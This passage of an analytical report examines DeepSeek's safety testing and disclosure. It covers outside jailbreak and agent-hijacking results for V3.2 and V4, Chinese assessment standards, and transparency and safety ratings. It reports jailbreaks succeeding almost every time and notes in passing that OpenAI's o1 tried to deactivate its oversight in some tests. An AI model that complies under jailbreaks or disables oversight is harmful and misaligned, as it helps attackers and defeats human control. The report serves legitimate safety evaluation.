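V3.2 did about as well as GPT-4o, an older American model, in a safety test of robot planning. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that 41.91% of malicious instructions led to physical harm in the tests when V3.2 did the planning, against 47.74% for GPT-4o. The best of the added safeguards cut V3.2's rate to 15.07%, so a company that builds on the weights can reduce the danger considerably.

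### V4: capability first, then safety

CAISI published an evaluation of V4-Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after the release, but it covered only capability and cost. The agency ran the weights on its own servers and had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly. CAISI estimated each model's overall capability $\theta$ from the formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

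where $p$ is the probability that the model solves a task of difficulty $\delta$. Examiners use the same approach to compare students who have answered different questions. After conversion to a more convenient scale, V4-Pro's rating was 800, against 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. The last gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as good.

CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek had estimated a gap of three to six months for reasoning. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, V4-Pro scored an estimated 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5. Its weaker hacking skill limits how much it could help an attacker, but the score doesn't show whether it would refuse.

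FAR.AI tested that ten days later, using DeepSeek's official paid service to ask V4-Pro for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every plain request. Under three kinds of attack, it complied in 98–100% of cases in every subject.

V4-Pro also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, so the attacks didn't make its answers much less useful.

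One of the three attacks was a public jailbreak written for V3.2. It worked on V4-Pro every time, without any changes. DeepSeek had either not tried to fix a known weakness or had tried and failed.

V4 had no failures on plain requests but failed almost every time under attack, which shows how misleading a single safety figure can be. If DeepSeek had put only the refusal rate for plain requests on V4's card, readers could have taken the model for one of the safest available. R1 had given unsafe answers to a quarter of DeepSeek's own plain questions, so DeepSeek has probably improved its training for such requests, but it doesn't seem to have made the refusals much harder to get around.

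DeepSeek's filter had reduced R1's rate of unsafe answers under attack to 4.3%. FAR.AI's result means that either the paid service for developers had no such filter in May 2026 or the filter didn't stop these attacks.

In the same month, *LITMUS* (2026) tested agents that control a real operating system. Attacks succeeded 71.5% of the time against V3.2. V4-Pro did worse in two of the five categories and better in the other three, and its overall attack success rate works out to about 70%. V4 was a much more capable agent than V3.2 but hardly any safer on this test.

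CAISI eventually tested V4's safety as a comparison for another company's model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, compared GLM-5.2 with V4, Kimi K2.6 and several US models. CAISI used the best of 31 public hijacking attacks for each task and attacks that an automated system adapted to each model. It also sent the models 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks and a set of sensitive biological queries, with and without jailbreaks.

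CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against both hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models, including V4. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also answered fewer of the biological queries than the other Chinese models, though many more than the US models. CAISI tested both GLM-5.2 and V4 without an added filter, so better training can evidently improve safety considerably.

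### Can outside tests replace the developer's own?

A company that publishes its weights arguably has less need to test them, because anyone else can. Outsiders have less reason to choose flattering tests, since they have no product to sell, and they can check one another's work. Before relying on its other results, CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own benchmark scores for V4-Pro to make sure it had set up the model correctly. Tong and colleagues published their benchmark, so others can run it on the same weights. Those weights stay the same once downloaded, unlike a hosted model, which a company can change without notice.

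People can also fix safety problems in an open model such as R1, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with o1. TechRepublic reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version of R1 that, according to Huawei, blocks nearly all common threats.

The tests came too late to affect the releases. FAR.AI published its results for V4-Pro 17 days after the weights were released, CAISI published its results for V3.1 after 40 days, and Tong and colleagues published theirs for Speciale after at least two months. CAISI's 94% for R1-0528 came four months after that model's release. A developer that finds such a figure before release can retrain the model, keep it behind a filter or decide that the risk is acceptable. After release, it can only do better with the next model. The V3.2 jailbreak still worked on V4-Pro, which suggests that DeepSeek doesn't always do so.

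Outside testers also don't know which safeguards DeepSeek intended a model to have, so they can't tell whether Speciale's behaviour was a mistake, an accepted trade-off or something nobody at DeepSeek had measured. They don't know what was in the training data either, so V3.2's 0.33% on plain requests could reflect a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, or training on questions very like the ones in public benchmarks. V4-Pro's capability scores give some reason to suspect the second kind of problem, since CAISI found that the model did worse on some benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including two that weren't public.

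Outside testers also have no duty to test any particular model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the Shanghai laboratory's study with 13 models available by the end of January 2026. None came from DeepSeek, although V3.2 had been out for two months. Other testers still use the original R1, which was a year old when *DeepSight* (2026) compared it with 13 other models. R1 ranked first for not hiding its abilities and last on two other measures, one of them a test of hazardous knowledge, but these results are of limited use to someone deciding whether to install V3.2.

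Outside testing is therefore a good check on a developer's claims but a poor substitute for the developer's own tests. Even the assessment of V4-Pro-0813 that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI appeared more than three months after the weights. Such delays matter least for a small update to a weak model and most for a model at the frontier of open weights, whose release can give attackers something new.

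### Objections to the tests

The obvious objection to CAISI's evaluations is that the agency belongs to a rival government. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency is to study models from China and assess "adversary AI systems". When the September report appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report was soon used politically. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a response that the report "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models.

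This is a good reason to separate the measurements from the conclusions drawn from them. A 94% compliance rate doesn't show that foreign AI in general is dangerous, and the later result for GLM-5.2 counts against that view. But the measurements fit what others have found. DeepSeek's own tests showed that R1 was very easy to jailbreak, and a Beijing institute found that Claude models resisted jailbreaks far better than either version of V3.2. CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek, for example that V4-Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

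FAR.AI's results also count against the charge of national bias. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used a common set of jailbreaks and reports large differences among American models. It found 63 jailbreaks that worked broadly against xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Weak safeguards are evidently not limited to Chinese models.

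The objection applies more strongly to the censorship test. CAISI chose the questions and decided which narratives were misleading, and NIST reports no test of whether the models repeat misleading claims by the US government. CAISI is probably right that DeepSeek's models lean towards the Chinese government's positions, but the figure of four times depends on the questions CAISI chose.

A more technical complaint is that CAISI's July 2026 safety tests compared US models that had their companies' filters switched on with V4, which had none. CAISI acknowledges this and warns that DeepSeek's own service might give different results. The difference makes the tests an unfair comparison of training methods, but it reflects what a malicious user would face, since he can run V4 without a filter but not GPT-5.5. He could also remove V4's refusals altogether by altering its weights, so CAISI treats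 its results as a lower limit on how easy the model is to misuse. The figures may well be too pessimistic for DeepSeek's chatbot, which does have a filter.

V3.2's failure rate varied widely between tests, from 9.6% in the Beijing study to 41.9% in the robot tests and 71.5% in *LITMUS*. Much of this variation comes from the different tasks, since a model that has learned not to write harmful text may still carry out a harmful command. The rates also depend on how testers combine their attacks. Tong and colleagues averaged five methods in the Beijing study, while CAISI's 2026 tests used the most effective public attack for each model. An average of 9.6% could come from one method that works 48% of the time and four that never work. A real attacker would use the one that works, so the Beijing study's averages probably make V3.2 look safer than it is.

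The most serious limitation of these tests, which DeepSeek's own tests of R1 share, is that they don't show how much a harmful answer would help someone do harm. CAISI's biological queries measure whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the details are correct. FAR.AI showed that V4-Pro stays capable when jailbroken, which makes it more likely that its harmful answers would be useful, but neither organisation compared beginners working with and without the model.

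## Whether DeepSeek tested without publishing, and how its disclosure compares

DeepSeek almost certainly tests its models for some kinds of harmful output without publishing the results, because Chinese rules on public chatbots call for such tests. There is much less evidence that it tested V3.1, V3.2 or V4 for dangerous abilities before release, or measured how the weights behave under attack. Compared with other developers, DeepSeek discloses a fair amount about how it builds its models and very little about their risks.

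### What the silence is worth

A reader who finds no safety results in the V3.2 report can't tell whether DeepSeek ran no tests or kept the results to itself. How strongly the silence points to missing tests depends on how often DeepSeek would publish results if it had them. Suppose the reader thinks at first that DeepSeek tested the model with probability $t$, and that it would publish any results with probability $p$. Once DeepSeek has released the model and published nothing, the probability that it ran no tests is

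$$\frac{1-t}{(1-t)+t(1-p)}$$

A reader who starts with a 50% probability that DeepSeek ran no tests, and expects it to publish nine times out of ten when it does run them, would raise that probability to 91% after finding no published results. If she expects it to publish only one time in ten, the probability rises only to 53%.

DeepSeek's record is closer to one in ten. It published R1's safety test results eight months after the weights, after *Nature*'s referees asked for more on safety, and it hasn't published comparable results since. Chang and Hsiao add that Beijing's caution leads Chinese companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. DeepSeek's silence about V3.2 is therefore weak evidence that it skipped testing.

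However, evidence that DeepSeek did one kind of testing doesn't show that it did others. It may have checked V3.2 for harmful answers but not for dangerous abilities.

### DeepSeek's statement about its own testing

In its explanation of its models for users, DeepSeek lists measures it takes while developing and running them, including an internal risk management system, safety assessments and red-team testing. The statement is undated, and DeepSeek doesn't name any model it tested, describe any test or give any results there.

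The statement lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination as risks of misuse. Weapons and cyberattacks aren't on the list, although "content safety" could cover requests for help with either. DeepSeek also describes AI technology as neutral and says the risks arise from how people apply it, which is an awkward position for a developer that can't control how people apply its weights.

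Nobody outside DeepSeek can check the sentence about testing. The same document also says that DeepSeek publishes "comprehensive technical reports for each model", which is true of its main releases but not of V3.1. The sentence about testing may overgeneralize in the same way, so it is reasonable evidence that DeepSeek does some testing but weak evidence that it tested any particular model.

### What Chinese rules require

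Chinese regulation provides firmer evidence. In July 2023, China adopted measures that require developers to register public chatbots and image generators with the government. *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's review of 2024, compares the process to licensing and counts 302 registered systems by the end of that year. The developer has to carry out a safety assessment, testing the model against a bank of questions. DeepSeek runs one of China's best-known chatbots, so it has presumably done this at least once.

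The Standardization Administration of China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) describes the assessment in detail. It took effect on 1 November 2025, a month before V3.2 came out. The standard is only recommended, but it supports the government's registration work, so companies have good reason to follow it. DeepSeek helped draft it, along with Alibaba, Baidu and several dozen other organisations, so it must know the procedure well.

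The standard lists 31 kinds of risk:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism or obscenity, and spreading false information.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy.
- Two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

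A provider must write at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. The questions must include at least 50 for each risk in the political and discrimination groups and 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them on politics and discrimination. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

There are also two sets of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. The model should refuse the questions in one set and answer those in the other, which cover subjects such as Chinese history, beliefs and gender. The second set is presumably meant to stop a provider from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive.

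The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A provider that follows the standard therefore tests the model without its filter, which is also how the open-weight model runs on a private computer. If DeepSeek assessed V3.2 this way, it has a safety figure for the unfiltered model, and that figure should be at least 90%.

The pass mark is not very demanding, since a model can give bad answers to one question in ten and still pass. But R1 might have failed, because only about 75% of its unfiltered answers to DeepSeek's own 1,120 questions were acceptable. V3.2-Speciale would have been borderline, since it gave harmful answers to 11.67% of the plain requests in the Beijing institute's tests. These comparisons are rough, because each test used different questions and categories.

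Even if a model passed, much of what worried the critics of V3.2 would also remain untested. The list of risks doesn't include help with chemical or biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, though its general entry for content prohibited by law would cover some harmful answers on these subjects. The rules for writing the questions also don't require jailbreaks, so a model like V4-Pro, which refused FAR.AI's plain requests but not its jailbreaks, could do very well.

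The rules also apply to services, so DeepSeek has to assess a model it offers to the public through its chatbot or its paid service for developers. Uploading weights to Hugging Face isn't such a service. DeepSeek usually releases a model both ways at once, so the assessment of the service would cover the same model. A developer that published only the weights could apparently skip the assessment.

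It is less clear how often DeepSeek repeats the process. Under the standard, providers need a procedure for reassessing a model after important updates. V3.2 and V4 would surely count as important, but the fixes in V3.1-Terminus might not. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that China can enforce the stricter provisions when companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. DeepSeek, for example, released V3.2-Exp one week after V3.1-Terminus.

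None of this obliges DeepSeek to publish results. In its standard, the Standardization Administration of China tells providers to disclose whom a service suits, its limitations, a summary of its models and algorithms, and what personal information it collects. DeepSeek's explanation for users covers much of this, and the company may have written it because of the standard. DeepSeek could comply with the whole standard without publishing any safety figures.

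Providers must also keep records of the training data they collect, check a sample from each source, and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. If DeepSeek follows these rules, it has the list of sources that is missing from its reports.

### A promise to test and a reported evaluation

DeepSeek has also promised to test its models. It was one of the first seventeen companies to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which appeared in December 2024, the month DeepSeek released V3. An unofficial English copy lists the company as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name, but Singer (2025) confirms in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that DeepSeek signed.

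The signatories promise to have specialists red-team their models "prior to their release or update". Taken literally, this covers every model from R1 onwards, including small updates such as V3-0324. The signatories also promise to take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects and to tell the public about potential risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others". V3.2's model card and report contain no information about such risks, but "or others" is broad enough to include DeepSeek's general explanation.

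For large models, the commitments prioritize testing how well a model understands, reasons and makes decisions, and how reliably it performs in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A company could concentrate on these tests and never test for weapons risks. Singer compares the text with the commitments that sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitments focus on setting red lines for severe risks and planning what to do if a model crosses one, while the Chinese commitments include more on the security of data and infrastructure.

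The text relies on self-discipline and sets no penalty for breaking a promise. It probably carries more weight than the lack of penalties suggests, because the think tank behind it belongs to China's industry ministry, and Singer notes that earlier pledges from the same alliance turned into regulation. DeepSeek's signature makes it somewhat more likely that the company red-teamed V3.1 and V3.2, but it doesn't show what the testers tried or how the models did.

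The only evidence specifically about "frontier" risks before late 2026 is a newspaper report. According to Chang and Hsiao, the South China Morning Post learned from unnamed sources that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of the risks its models posed to public safety and social stability. The scope and date are unknown, and DeepSeek could not be reached for comment. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek has tested for serious risks and withheld the results. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the evaluation covered V3.1 or V3.2, whether the testers used the model with or without its filter, or whether the results were reassuring or alarming.

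### How Stanford scored DeepSeek's disclosure

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the most systematic comparison of what developers publish. It scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing; 30 cover the model itself, including tests and release; and 36 cover its use after release.

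For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. The companies could then respond before the scores became final.

DeepSeek scored 32, against an average of 41. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. Alibaba, the only other Chinese company in the index, scored 26.

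DeepSeek's total is low entirely because of the indicators on use. Adding up the entries in Stanford CRFM's report on the company gives 11 points out of 34 for resources (the average was 9.2) and 14 out of 30 for the model (the average was 13.8). DeepSeek got 7 out of 36 for use after release, where the average was 17.8 and no company scored lower.

It got those seven points for things like showing users the model's reasoning and stating who may use its services. It got none for rewarding people who find flaws or for promising not to sue researchers who test its products in good faith. DeepSeek's terms of use prohibit people from probing its systems for vulnerabilities without permission, but outsiders can still test the downloaded weights freely.

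DeepSeek scored zero for risk evaluation. To earn the point, a developer has to evaluate a model's risks before release and publish the results at release. R1's safety report was eight months late, so it doesn't qualify. But Stanford CRFM gave a different reason for the zero, that there was no information about risk evaluations. This is wrong, because the *Nature* supplement, which the compilers used for several other indicators, contains the safety report.

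They also gave no points for how DeepSeek protects its own products against attack, or for the protections it recommends to other developers. DeepSeek had published the filter's review prompt and advised other developers to build something similar. Correcting both scores would raise the total to 34, still well below average.

DeepSeek's zero for compute is strict but follows the rules, because the indicator normally requires a total in FLOP and DeepSeek published GPU-hours. It did get points for training duration and for the type and number of chips.

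A company's score on the index also depends partly on whether it cooperated. The seven companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than the six, including DeepSeek, whose reports Stanford's team compiled. DeepSeek seems to have replied at some point, because the entry on government commitments begins "We also participated" and defends the company's position. The entry argues that China relies on formal law and supervision, so voluntary commitments are a poor basis for comparing companies. That is a fair point about commitments, but Chinese law doesn't require DeepSeek to publish its test results either.

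### The same indicators applied to V3.2

Stanford scored R1 because it was DeepSeek's flagship model in May 2025. The V3.2 scores in the table below are informal and are not Stanford's. They come from applying the wording of six indicators to V3.2's report and cards, and to the earlier documents these build on.

| Indicator | R1, official score | V3.2, informal score | Reason for V3.2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
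| Size of training data | 1 | 1 | About 16.6 trillion tokens before post-training |
| Total training compute | 0 | 0 | No FLOP and no GPU-hours |
| Duration of training | 1 | 0 | No days or hours |
| Training hardware | 1 | 0 | No type or number of chips |
| Stages of training | 1 | 1 | Continued training, specialists, distillation and reinforcement learning all described |
| Risk evaluation at release | 0 | 0 | No results |

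R1 gets four points and V3.2 gets two. V3.2's point for data size is generous, because a reader has to add up figures from the V3 paper, the V3.1 card and the V3.2 report, and the post-training data is missing. But Stanford also combined two documents to give R1 the same point.

These six indicators cover the subjects on which DeepSeek's later documents are weakest, so they don't indicate V3.2's total score. V3.2 would probably do as well as R1 on capability tests or architecture, for example. A yes-or-no score can also miss a change. Both models get zero for compute, although DeepSeek published GPU-hours for R1 but not for V3.2.

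### Open and closed developers

IBM's Granite 3.3 shows that a company can publish a model's weights and also document its risks. Wan and colleagues give the highest scores in the index's three parts as 34, 28 and 33, which add up to IBM's total of 95, so IBM must have had the top score in all three. The 28 is for the part on the model, which has 30 indicators, so IBM missed two. One of those was the overlap between training data and test questions, which no company disclosed adequately. IBM therefore met at least nine of the ten indicators on risks and safeguards, compared with DeepSeek's two.

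IBM is in an easier position than DeepSeek. It sells mainly to other businesses, which may well ask for this information before they buy, and Granite isn't competing to be the strongest reasoning model. The score also measures only disclosure, so a company can earn points by publishing mediocre tests. But IBM's example does show that a company can publish full safety documentation for a model with open weights, so releasing the weights is no excuse for leaving it out.

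OpenAI and DeepSeek each disclose roughly what the other leaves out. For its o3 model, OpenAI met none of the four indicators on basic model information, such as size and architecture, while DeepSeek met three. Of the 34 indicators on resources, OpenAI met at most three for o3, and DeepSeek met 11.

OpenAI discloses far more about safety than DeepSeek does. Singer notes that OpenAI's earlier o1 model had a "medium" rating for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had tried to deactivate its oversight in 5% of cases in a test. R1 roughly equalled o1 in mathematics and coding. It may have been weaker in biology or chemistry, but DeepSeek published no rating that would show whether it was, and it released the model's weights.

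DeepSeek's lead over OpenAI on architecture also comes partly from publishing its weights. Running the weights requires a configuration file that specifies the network's dimensions, and Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek a point for that file. A developer that publishes weights has to reveal most of the architecture, but it can choose whether to publish safety results. This may be why open-weight developers' scores in the index differ so much, with IBM and AI21 Labs averaging 81 points and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaging 30.

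### The safety grades of July 2026

The latest independent grades for DeepSeek are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026, about six weeks after the release of V4. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba | OpenAI | Anthropic |
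|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | D− | C− | C− | C | B− |
| Safety frameworks | F | D− | D− | C+ | B− |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | D− | C | B |
| Information sharing | D− | D | D | B− | B+ |
| Overall score | F (0.47) | D− (0.88) | D− (0.87) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) |

DeepSeek came eighth, ahead of the French company Mistral. DeepSeek had scored 1.02, a D, in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Its score then fell more than any other company's, though xAI's fell almost as much. The release of V4 without safety results may have contributed to the drop. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

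The other Chinese companies did only slightly better. All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests of dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and testing by outsiders before release. The summary praises Z.ai for being more transparent than its Chinese peers and Alibaba for disclosing more about its models' tendency to misbehave, but lists no progress for DeepSeek. The panel thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, and it described leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance as "complete passivity".

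Some criteria put DeepSeek at a disadvantage. Information sharing includes five indicators on voluntary initiatives: a G7 reporting process, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, a statement on superintelligence, and the institute's own survey. It doesn't include the Chinese commitments that DeepSeek signed. But these are only five of 37 indicators, and Alibaba, which also didn't answer the survey, scored nearly twice as high as DeepSeek. The panel also included Yi Zeng, the head of the Beijing institute that tested V3.2.

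A more important limitation is that the experts graded companies mostly on public evidence. An F for risk assessment means they saw almost no sign of adequate testing, so a company that tests in secret would get the same grade. The survey included six questions on outside testing before release, which let companies describe their testing without publishing the results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, but DeepSeek did not.

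DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks is out of date, because the company had no published framework in June but published its risk policy in December. The new release committee would probably also earn DeepSeek Stanford's point for internal oversight. The grade for risk assessment is harder to improve, since the Future of Life Institute counts only assessments a company has carried out on its current models.
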